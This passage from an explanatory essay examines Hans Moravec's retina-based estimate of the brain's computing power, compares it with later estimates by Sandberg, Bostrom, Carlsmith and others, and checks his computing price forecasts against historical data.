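The size of the retina matters if the estimate depends on volume, and Moravec published different dimensions for it. In 1998 he described it as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. In 1999 he described it as about two centimeters across and the same thickness, but counted only a layer a tenth of a millimeter thick, which contains the cells that process the image. He estimated that this layer weighs 0.02 grams and that the brain weighs 75,000 times as much. Both times, he rounded his estimate for the brain to 100 million MIPS.

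Neither set of dimensions quite matches the ratio given with it. A patch one centimeter square and half a millimeter thick has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimeters, 1/30,000 of the brain's. A ratio of 100,000 would require a patch of that thickness to be about five and a half millimeters on a side. A disc two centimeters across and a tenth of a millimeter thick weighs about 0.03 grams, not 0.02.

Carlsmith's report cites a retinal area of 2,500 square millimeters and an average thickness of 0.16 millimeters, from a book by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar. These dimensions give the retina a volume of 0.4 cubic centimeters, which makes the brain less than 4,000 times as large. The cited area must be too big, because a human eyeball is about 24 millimeters across and its entire inner surface is only about 1,800 square millimeters. The retina covers roughly two thirds of that, or 1,200 square millimeters.

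The table shows how the estimate changes if the retina's 1,000 MIPS and the brain's 1,500 cubic centimeters stay fixed.

| Basis for the comparison | Size of the retina | Brain divided by retina | Estimate for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's 1998 dimensions | At most 0.05 cm³ | At least 30,000 | At least 30 million MIPS |
| Moravec's 1999 weight | 0.02 g | 75,000 | 75 million MIPS |
| Moravec's 1999 dimensions, processing layer only | 0.03 cm³ | 48,000 | 48 million MIPS |
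| Moravec's 1999 dimensions, full thickness | 0.16 cm³ | 9,500 | 9.5 million MIPS |
| Sarpeshkar's area and thickness | 0.4 cm³ | 3,750 | 3.8 million MIPS |
| 1,200 mm² at Sarpeshkar's thickness | 0.19 cm³ | 7,800 | 7.8 million MIPS |
| Number of neurons (86 billion against 100 million) | 100 million neurons | 860 | 0.9 million MIPS |

The thickness is uncertain too. A 2005 Scientific American article about chips modeled on the retina also gives half a millimeter. With a realistic retinal area of 1,200 square millimeters, scaling by volume gives about 2.5 million MIPS at that thickness and 12.5 million at Moravec's tenth of a millimeter. These estimates are close to his 1988 figure of 10 million MIPS and 8 to 40 times lower than the figure he published in 1998.

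Carlsmith's report also compares the brain and the retina by energy use, which gives a ratio of about 4,000, and by synapses, which gives 100,000 to a million. The synapse comparison is the only one that could put the brain above 100 million MIPS, but it relies on a figure of a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith could not find the source of that figure. Scaling up Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina by all the methods gives a range of 1 million to 1 billion MIPS for the brain.

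A thousandfold range matters less for the dates than for the estimate. If the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles every year, as Moravec believed it did in the 1990s, a tenfold error moves the date by a little over three years, and the whole range spans ten years. If it doubled every two years, the range would span twenty years.

### Sandberg's objections

The journal that published the 1998 paper also carried *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), in which the economist Robin Hanson and several others questioned Moravec, and he replied. Of the commentators, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg dealt most closely with the brain estimate. He thought it fairly robust overall but doubted that the retina was representative of the rest of the brain.

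Sandberg argued that the retina is a highly optimized and repetitive structure whose cells are spread apart because it has to be flat to do its job. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might have much more computing power. Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical, and said he would have used another part of the brain if he had known of one whose work a computer program could convincingly match. He thought his figure for the brain could be too high or too low. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into average tissue, which would make the figure too high. But the retina also has to be transparent, since light passes through it to reach the light-sensing cells. Evolution had more freedom in other parts of the brain and may have found better solutions there, which would make the figure too low.

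Sandberg also preferred to count neurons, because differences in tissue make volumes hard to compare. He put the brain at 100 billion to a trillion neurons, only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too small. But replacing Moravec's ratio of 100,000 with Sandberg's lowers the estimate to 1 to 10 million MIPS, so Moravec's figure would be 10 to 100 times too large. Moravec defended the use of volume in his reply and did not mention the error. The upper end of Sandberg's count is also too high, since the modern figure is about 86 billion neurons.

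Sandberg's second argument for a higher number started from the cortex instead of the retina. The cortex, he wrote, has about 30 billion cells in columns of around 100, or roughly 100 million columns. If each column links to 1 percent of the others, there are 100 trillion links. At 100 spikes a second on each link and one instruction per spike, matching the cortex would take 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate for the whole brain.

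The result depends heavily on the firing rate. At one spike a second on each link, the same calculation gives exactly Moravec's 100 million MIPS. Carlsmith's report expresses strong doubt that neurons average 100 spikes a second. A column pools the output of many neurons, so its combined rate could be that high, but each neuron's spikes would then travel along only some of the column's links. Sandberg's cell count is also nearly double the 16 billion cortical neurons given in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022).

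Moravec rejected the whole approach, replying that the number of switching events is a poor measure of how much useful computing a system does because the system's structure can make a huge difference: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". This is a good reason to prefer the retina conversion, but also to distrust his own 1976 estimate, which counted 40 billion neurons switching a thousand times a second.

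### Volume against neuron count

Moravec used an argument about evolution to defend scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume. Two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so natural selection can favor either. It should therefore maximize computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. A large neuron with ten thousand synapses might do as much computing as 50 small ones.

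Moravec's scaling implies that an average neuron in the brain does about a hundred times as much computing as one in the retina. The retina's 1,000 MIPS come to about 10 instructions a second for each of its 100 million neurons, while the brain's 100 million MIPS come to 1,000 for each of its 100 billion. Leaving out the light-sensing cells narrows the gap, since the retina has only some tens of millions of other neurons, but it remains large.

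Comparisons between species are evidence against using volume to estimate a brain's computing power. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* reports about 7,000 neurons per milligram of brain tissue in elephants, 25,000 in humans and up to 200,000 in birds, and argues that the number of neurons in the cortex is one of the better guides to an animal's intelligence. If computing power depended on volume alone, a crow's brain would have no more of it per gram than an elephant's. Moravec himself wrote in the 1976 essay that some birds, though limited in size by the need to fly, had reached an intellectual level comparable to the highest mammals. He also wrote that elephants have a brain six times the size of ours, which by his later method would be equivalent to 600 million MIPS.

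Counting neurons also gives odd results within the human brain. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, has about 69 billion neurons, four fifths of the brain's total, in a tenth of its mass. Most of them are tiny cells with few synapses. Scaling by neuron count would give the cerebellum most of the brain's computing power, even though some people born without one seem to lose little intelligence. Moravec's reason for not treating all neurons alike is therefore sound, but it doesn't follow that every gram of brain tissue does the same amount of computing.

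### Microtubules

Another commenter, Paul Hughes, objected that Moravec treated each neuron as a simple on-off switch. Hughes suggested that microtubules, tiny protein tubes in a neuron's internal skeleton, might also process information. If they did, Moravec would have to raise his estimate at least a hundredfold.

Moravec answered that his comparison starts from what the whole retina achieves rather than from neurons. A 1,000-MIPS computer can do something similar with high-definition television pictures. Whatever goes on inside the cells has already contributed to the retina's result, so the figure would have to rise only if the retina produced results that nobody yet suspected.

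Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, replied to Hughes that there was no evidence that microtubules compute anything. He pointed out that all animal and plant cells have them, so they cannot explain why minds depend on brains in particular. He added that the standard electrical model of the neuron, which is much more complex than an on-off switch, describes the behavior of real neurons very well.

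Moravec's answer is right about the retina, and it shows the advantage of measuring a function instead of counting parts. The 1976 estimate lacked this advantage because it assumed that a neuron is either on or off. Even the later method could give a wrong estimate for the whole brain if neurons elsewhere use mechanisms that the retina lacks. Carlsmith's report mentions one candidate, computation within the branches through which neurons receive signals. This computation also occurs in the retina, but much of the research on it concerns a type of cell in the cortex.

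### Programs for the rest of the brain

Even if brain tissue does the same amount of computing everywhere, the estimate assumes that someone can write efficient programs for all of it. Such programs existed for edge detection, but Moravec had nothing to measure for most of what the brain does. In Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, he conceded that most of the brain was still mysterious, but said all its neurons seemed to do about as much work as those in the visual system. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the step from the retina to the brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

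Moravec's estimate assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, using a million instructions a second for the whole group. He accepted that the resulting 1,000 instructions a second per neuron are probably too few to simulate a single neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. *Ripples and Puddles* acknowledges that a program that imitated the brain in finer detail would need more computing, perhaps much more. He also noted that a general-purpose computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine built for a single task, so specialized hardware could do the job with less.

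The retina is an especially poor guide to learning, because it probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain does, and the edge-detecting programs Moravec compared it with did not learn. He expected robots to need a lot of learning, but wanted most of it done on large computers at the factory. These would process the training data and distill the results into efficient programs, which the manufacturer would copy into every robot. He thought the factory computers might have 1,000 times the power of the robot's own, which would be 100 billion MIPS for a robot with a 100-million-MIPS computer.

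## Independent estimates of the brain's computing power

Moravec's last estimate for the brain was 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations a second. Other researchers, using other methods, have reached estimates from about 10¹² to 10⁴³. The estimates differ mostly because researchers have different ideas of what the computer should do, and much less because they disagree about the brain.

### Matching a function or copying a mechanism

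A computer can copy only what a brain does, or also how the brain does it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. A faithful copy of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

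Copying how a system works usually takes far more computing than doing the same task. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, illustrates this with a graphics chip, the V100, which has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. An engineer who did not understand the chip might allow one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The chip does about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, so that estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Neuroscientists who count synapses and spikes could be making the same mistake, because they don't know which level of the brain's machinery matters. Their estimates could also be too low if their models leave out something the brain relies on.

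Moravec wanted only to match the function. Most of the other estimates start from the mechanism.

### Bostrom's count of signals

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. He gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations a second, although his numbers multiply to 2.5 × 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He therefore used 10¹⁷ as an upper bound and Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower one.

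Like Sandberg, Bostrom assumed far too high a firing rate. At Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spike a second, Bostrom's formula gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. This one inflated number accounts for most of the thousandfold gap between Bostrom's estimate and Moravec's. Many other writers have multiplied synapses by firing rates in the same way, with results from 10¹² to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith points out that these estimates can't confirm one another, because they would all be wrong if the basic approach were wrong.

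Bostrom's dates for the hardware held up well. He expected the best supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005, and by 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷.

In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom mentions an estimate based on the early stages of hearing that also comes to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got the same figure from Lloyd Watts's programs for locating sounds. This approach comes closest to repeating Moravec's method with a different sense. The result supports his number, but it also depends on his assumption that the rest of the brain resembles a well-understood sensory part.

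### The levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and running a working copy of it as software. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, estimated the computing power this would take. For most of the eleven levels of detail they considered, they multiplied the number of parts in the model by the operations needed to update each part and the number of updates a second. They also projected when $1 million would buy enough computing. The earlier year in the table assumes that prices fall as fast as they had for supercomputers, and the later year assumes the slower pace of ordinary computers.

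| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Year at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of 100 million groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 to 2023 |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | The same, plus concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |

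These figures are very rough. Carlsmith noticed that the inputs for level 4 (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed result.

Level 3 is the closest to Moravec's approach. Each of its 100 million groups would contain about 1,000 neurons, the same number he had in mind. The roadmap assigns each group 10 million operations a second and Moravec assigned one million, so the two estimates differ only tenfold.

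In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants seemed to think that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. That implies 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10,000 to 100 billion times Moravec's figure. But emulation is a harder task than building Moravec's robot, which only has to be as capable as a person. An emulation has to preserve one person's memories and skills, which is why some participants thought it would need at least level 4 or 5.

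The right level of detail depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that behavior at one scale can be followed without tracking the smaller ones. A programmer can ignore the exact currents in a computer and follow only the ones and zeros, because small variations in current do not change the logic. Turbulent water has no such separation, because small eddies affect large ones. Nobody has established where the brain has one, if it has one at all. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which biological details matter as an unresolved question.

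### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. He gave most weight to one that adds up the computation needed to reproduce the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spike a second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations each time a spike arrives, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes about as much computation again, from 100 FLOP/s per neuron with the simplest model to a million with a detailed one. Learning could also require up to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He expected the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, to add little.

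The range depends heavily on counting computation only when a spike arrives. If the model had to update every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, it would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's second method is Moravec's, which Carlsmith applied to the visual cortex as well as the retina. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, needs about a billion operations per picture. At ten pictures a second, that is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guessed that the equivalent work occupies between 1 percent of the primary visual cortex and 10 percent of the whole visual cortex. Scaling up by his neuron counts gives between 10¹² and 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain, without allowing for what people see that the network misses. Moravec's figure falls within this range, but the percentages are little more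 than guesses, because it is hard to say what share of the cortex does the same work as the network.

The third method sets an upper limit using Landauer's principle, a principle of physics that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than roughly 10²² bits a second. The fourth method starts from how much the brain's parts communicate and assumes the same ratio of communication to calculation as in existing computers. The research group AI Impacts got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s this way, but Carlsmith did not check its work.

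Carlsmith concluded that, more likely than not, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10 percent. Both judgments concern how much computing power would be enough, and the brain might use more than the task requires, just as an old bridge might contain more bricks than a bridge needs. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is a tenth of Carlsmith's best guess and well inside his main range.

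### Whether 1,000 MIPS is still enough for a retina

Moravec's estimate of 1,000 MIPS covers only detecting edges and motion. Biologists now count about 20 types of retinal ganglion cell in humans. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that it probably has a hundred cell types and is no simpler than other neural circuits.

To estimate the computing power needed to do everything the retina does, Carlsmith used two neural networks that predict when ganglion cells will fire. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained theirs on data from salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, close to the limit of about 0.8 set by the cells' own variability. Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate retinas, and their network captured about 80 percent of the variation that a model could explain.

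| Basis | Operations a second per ganglion cell | Whole retina | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1,000 | 10⁹ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | 10⁷ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Batty and colleagues | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ |

The last column is so wide because it covers all of Carlsmith's ratios of brain to retina, from 1,000 to a million.

The number of operations needed per cell is very uncertain. The salamander network needs 20 billion operations to predict one cell for one second, but only 22.4 billion to predict 2,500 cells, because the cells share every layer except the last. The figure per cell is therefore 20 billion if the network predicts one cell, but about 9 million if it predicts 2,500. Carlsmith used the lower figure for this network. He did not know how the number of operations in the primate network would grow with the number of cells, so he assumed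 a separate network for every cell.

Both networks could still be too small, since they learned from a narrow range of black-and-white scenes, in patches of at most 50 by 50 pixels, and did not adjust to changes in lighting. But there are better reasons to think they are larger than necessary. EfficientNet-B2 identifies what is in a larger, color picture with half the computing of the salamander network. Much simpler models also predict ganglion cells well. In a 2016 talk, Meister reported one whose predictions had a correlation of 80 percent with the cells' responses to a nature-like film. The cells' responses to repeated showings of the film had a correlation of 85 to 90 percent with each other.

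Sarpeshkar, the engineer whose retinal dimensions Carlsmith used, estimated the retina's computing power at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s or more. He counted one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second. The source of his figure of a billion synapses is hard to trace, but his result is close to the 15,000 MIPS that Moravec's formula gives with less favorable inputs.

The estimate of 1,000 MIPS therefore still holds for detecting edges and movement across the visual field, but it is a minimum for everything the retina does, and 10,000 MIPS is a better guess. This correction hardly changes Moravec's total of 100 million MIPS, because he also overestimated the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. With a realistic size for the retina, the ratio is about 8,000 instead of 100,000, and 8,000 retinas at 10,000 MIPS come to 80 million MIPS. However, the cortex has many more feedback loops than the retina,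 so it may need more computing per cubic centimeter.

### A deep network for one neuron

One experiment points to a far higher estimate of the brain's computing power. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to predict the behavior of a detailed computer model of a single large cortical neuron. To predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond, they needed a network seven layers deep with 128 channels in each layer. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the surrounding voltage, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

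Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, 20 million times what Moravec allowed per neuron. With one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons, the total is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The result raises estimates based on copying the brain neuron by neuron, because it suggests that simple models of a neuron miss much of what the cell does. It gives no reason to raise an estimate like Moravec's, which depends on what a whole piece of tissue achieves. Predicting something can take far more computing than the thing performs. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, but Carlsmith notes that the hurricane can't do the supercomputer's work.

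Even for neuron-by-neuron copies, the figure may be much too high. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might do the same job. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that the branching shape of a neuron's input fibers limits how much computation they can add. In Carlsmith's illustration, a simple model neuron that sums 1,000 inputs requires 1,010 operations. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own processing step, raises the total only to 1,120. The estimate falls by less if the model has to recompute every branch each millisecond.

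Beniaguev and colleagues also proposed a test in which a real neuron of this type would be taught to recognize handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do as much useful computing as large networks. Christiano, whom Carlsmith consulted, was very skeptical that it would work.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The latest estimates are higher than Moravec's, but they are based on little new evidence about the brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, give or take a factor of ten, and says that the question of the brain's computing power "has no canonical answer".

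*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates the brain's computing power at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 6.24 × 10¹⁸ when calculated from the brain's storage capacity. The range comes from multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per update and 1,000 to 2,000 updates a second, the fastest a neuron can fire. If a model needed these operations only when a neuron fired, about once a second, the same formula would give 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a range that includes Moravec's figure.

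Speed alone may also be an inadequate measure of the hardware needed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have run simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips. The main hardware limits on simulations at the scale of mammal brains are now memory and the connections between chips.

### How an error in the estimate moves the date

Each tenfold error in the brain estimate takes 3.3 doublings of price-performance to make up.

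| If the brain needs | Times Moravec's figure | Delay if computing doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's best guess) | 10 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 10¹⁶ (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*) | 100 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's upper bound) | 1,000 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 10¹⁸ (the roadmap's spiking neurons) | 10,000 | 13.3 years | 26.6 years |
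| 2 × 10²¹ (a deep network for every neuron) | 20 million | 24 years | 49 years |

With Bostrom's upper bound, Moravec's forecast of a $1,000 brain-equivalent computer before 2030 would slip to 2040 or 2050. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power were too high by the same factor, the date would move earlier by the same number of years. Sandberg and Bostrom used the rule that computing power per dollar grows tenfold about every five years. Their price data implied 3.7 to 6.4 years, or a doubling every 1.1 to 1.9 years.

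The assumed doubling time can affect the forecast as much as the estimate of the brain's computing power. By Moravec's figures, a personal computer in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of what he thought was needed to match the brain. Closing that gap takes about 20 doublings, so personal computers would have reached his figure in about 2017 if speed doubled every year, or would reach it in about 2037 if speed doubled every two years. At the slower pace, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would also shift the date by about 20 years.

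## Price records for computing, projected and actual

Moravec needed to know how fast computing was getting cheaper to turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date. He drew one price curve for the 1976 essay, another for *Mind Children* in 1988, and a third for the 1998 paper and the book *Robot*. All three matched past prices fairly well. How well they predicted later prices depends on the starting price he chose and, after about 2004, on the kind of chip used for comparison.

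### The transistor chart of 1976

The first curve tracked the price of a single transistor, the basic electronic switch. Moravec found prices of $100 in 1951, $10 in 1957, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965. By 1976 a transistor inside a $5 pocket calculator cost a twentieth of a cent. He summarized this as a tenfold fall every five years, counting gains in speed and reliability. The first and last prices are consistent with this rate, since a 200,000-fold fall in 25 years is tenfold every 4.7 years. Complete small computers on the same chart got cheaper a little more slowly, from $100,000 in 1962 to $10,000 in 1968 and $1,000 in 1974. He seems not to have corrected for inflation, but general prices only about doubled over the period.

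At that pace, computing would get a hundred times cheaper in ten years. Moravec forecast a thousandfold fall, with a steep drop in the first five years, because he thought processors were about to reach a mass market. Once a product is cheap enough for ordinary buyers, he argued, competition and mass production can cut its price a hundredfold in five years. He had seen this with transistor radios and was watching it happen with calculators and digital watches. He expected processors to go into stoves, washing machines, televisions and cars soon.

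### Why the 1976 forecast missed by a factor of 10,000

Moravec's forecast depended on a machine of nearly PDP-10 speed costing $1 by 1986. By his later figures, 1 MIPS cost about $10,000 in the mid-1980s and $1,000 in 1990. The mid-1980s price was ten times his 1976 starting price of $1,000. Computing did not get more expensive in those years, so his starting price must have been much too low.

That $1,000 paid for an LSI-11, a small 16-bit processor that sold for under $500 in large quantities, and $500 worth of memory. Together they had only about a sixteenth of the PDP-10's memory. At the chart's price of a tenth of a cent per bit for memory chips, the PDP-10's 9.4 million bits would have cost about $9,400. The starting price was therefore at least ten times too low, even without a disk or a power supply.

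The gap is wider for complete computers. Moravec recalled in 2004 that AI laboratories in the 1970s used million-dollar machines that ran at about 1 MIPS. The same speed cost about $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 in the mid-1980s and $1,000 in 1990. Prices therefore fell close to tenfold every five years, the same rate as in the transistor chart. On these figures, the projection's starting price was wrong by a factor of 1,000 and its predicted fall by a factor of ten, for a combined error of 10,000 times.

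A longer price record suggests a different breakdown of the error. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation and the abacus to the computers of 2006. He found that the inflation-adjusted price of computing fell by 22 percent a year (on a logarithmic scale) in the decade from 1975, or about ninefold in total. This was the slowest progress since the Second World War, and he could not explain it. If he is right, the predicted fall and the starting price were each wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

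Moravec's forecast would have been much more accurate if he had followed his own chart. If the price per MIPS fell tenfold every five years, it would take 30 years to drop from $1 million to $1, which gives 2006. Ordinary personal computers reached 1,000 MIPS, at very roughly a dollar per MIPS, between about 2000 and 2003.

### How Moravec rated old computers

For *Mind Children* he switched from transistors to whole computers, and needed one scale for machines with very different designs. Nordhaus, who used the same scale for some of his own data, gives the formula as:

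Power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The numerator is the number of bits of information in one instruction, a measure derived from the count of possible next states in the 1976 essay. The denominator is the average time per instruction, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For a computer with 32-bit words and about a million words of memory, each instruction counts for 6 + 20 + 16 = 42 bits. If the machine adds in 1 microsecond and multiplies in 5, the average time is 1.5 microseconds and the rating is 28 million bits a second. Doubling its memory would raise the rating by about 2 percent, while halving both times would double it, so the formula mostly measures arithmetic speed.

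The main advantage of Moravec's formula is that the figures it needs exist for almost every computer since 1940 and can be estimated for older calculators. But it leaves out many operations that modern computers spend their time on, and it ignores improvements in software. Nordhaus checked whether this had distorted the trend over a century and a half by timing a personal computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By Moravec's formula, the machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person with pencil and paper. Nordhaus's own index, which switches to modern benchmark programs for recent machines, gave a similar figure of 410 billion.

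### The curve that bent upward

In 1988, Moravec forecast that 10 teraops of computing power would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. The price would fall 10,000-fold in about 20 years, so the amount of computing a dollar buys would double every 18 months.

By 1998 Moravec thought the pace had quickened. His new graph showed how many MIPS $1,000 had bought in about 150 machines built from 1900 to 1997. Steady doubling would make a straight line on its scale, where each step up is a thousandfold increase, but his line bent upward. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) put the doubling time at two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) credits students in a New York University class with the data for 1987 to 1994. Moravec's *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT* labels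 the underlying table "prices before inflation correction", which implies that he corrected the prices in the graph.

| Period | Doubling time according to Moravec | Doubling time from Nordhaus's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 2 years | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 2 years | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 2 years, then 18 months | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 18 months, then 1 year | 0.9 years |
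| 1995–2006 | 1 year (to 1997) | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus's prices confirm the rapid progress of the 1990s but not the steady acceleration. In his series, progress slowed for three decades and then sped up abruptly around 1985. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), much of the data in the 2001 version of Nordhaus's study came from *Mind Children*. The 2007 version cites other sources for most of its electronic computers, including US Army manuals and a list compiled by John McCallum.

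Others also saw the upward bend that Moravec described. Statistical tests in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* could not reject growth with ever shorter doubling times, though the paper questioned whether such growth could last.

The one-year doubling time is slightly too short even for the 1990s. By Moravec's numbers, personal computers went from 10 MIPS in 1993 to 30 in 1995 and just over 100 in 1997, doubling about every 14 months. He also didn't always compare machines at the same price. His 1-MIPS machine of 1990 was a low-end computer costing $1,000, while the personal computers researchers used later in the decade cost a few thousand.

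### From 500 MIPS to 100 million

A home computer that ran at 500 MIPS in 1999 would have to become 200,000 times as fast, which is about 17.6 doublings, to reach the 100 million MIPS that Moravec estimated was needed to match a human brain.

| Doubling time | Date for 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|
| 12 months | About 2017 |
| 18 months | About 2025 |
| 24 months | About 2034 |

In the 1998 paper, Moravec wrote that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s "at the present rate", but the rate he gave for the late 1990s implies 2017. Meeting his date of "before 2030" requires a doubling only every 21 months. His forecast was therefore much more cautious than the curve he based it on, and it could hold even if growth slowed considerably.

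Moravec did not expect a slowdown. If anything, he thought the graph hinted at still shorter doubling times. To those who warned that chips were near their limits, he replied that engineers had said the same in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometers across. They had worried about heat, leaking signals and stray impurities. Manufacturers then solved these problems with ideas already in research laboratories, and progress sped up. He expected this to happen again, with existing methods lasting another decade and switches that exploit the wave nature of electrons then gradually taking over.

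The history was a fair answer to people who predicted a sudden stop, but a weaker reason to expect progress to continue at the same speed, because engineers can solve a problem and still make slower progress than before. Of the worries on the 1996 list that Moravec dismissed, heat turned out to be the one that mattered for ordinary processors.

### Ordinary processors after 2004

For decades, chipmakers could shrink transistors and gain speed without extra heat, because a smaller transistor used proportionately less power. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2004, and clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes each second) stalled soon afterward. Manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. This helps with work that can be split up, but does little for a program whose steps must run in order.

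Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's record to 2022 with a standard set of test programs. They measured both how fast a computer finishes a single task and how much work it gets through with all its cores busy. Their published rates are powers of ten, which convert to these doubling times for performance per dollar, after inflation:

| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
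|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, all cores, whole-number work | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Ordinary processors, single task, whole-number work | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Graphics processors, 32-bit arithmetic | No data | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 3.7 years |

The 12.5-year figure is so uncertain that the data are consistent with no progress. For single tasks involving decimal numbers, the price of computing rose after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and the pandemic chip shortages may have contributed. Their tests mainly cover business servers rather than home computers.

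The all-cores measure is the closest to Moravec's MIPS, since he counted a machine's total speed. If $1,000 bought about 1,000 MIPS in 2000, it would have bought roughly 500,000 MIPS by 2022. This estimate is very rough, but even an error of several times would not make Moravec's forecasts correct. Ordinary processors still provided only about a twentieth of the 10 million MIPS that he expected $1,000 to buy by 2030 in his first book, and a two-hundredth of the 100 million he expected by then in the 1998 paper. At the pace of 2015 to 2022, they would reach those levels in the late 2040s and the late 2060s, respectively.

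### Graphics processors

Graphics processing units (GPUs) kept the price of computing falling. Engineers designed them to draw video games, which requires doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. From about 2010, researchers increasingly used them to train neural networks, which requires much the same kind of calculation.

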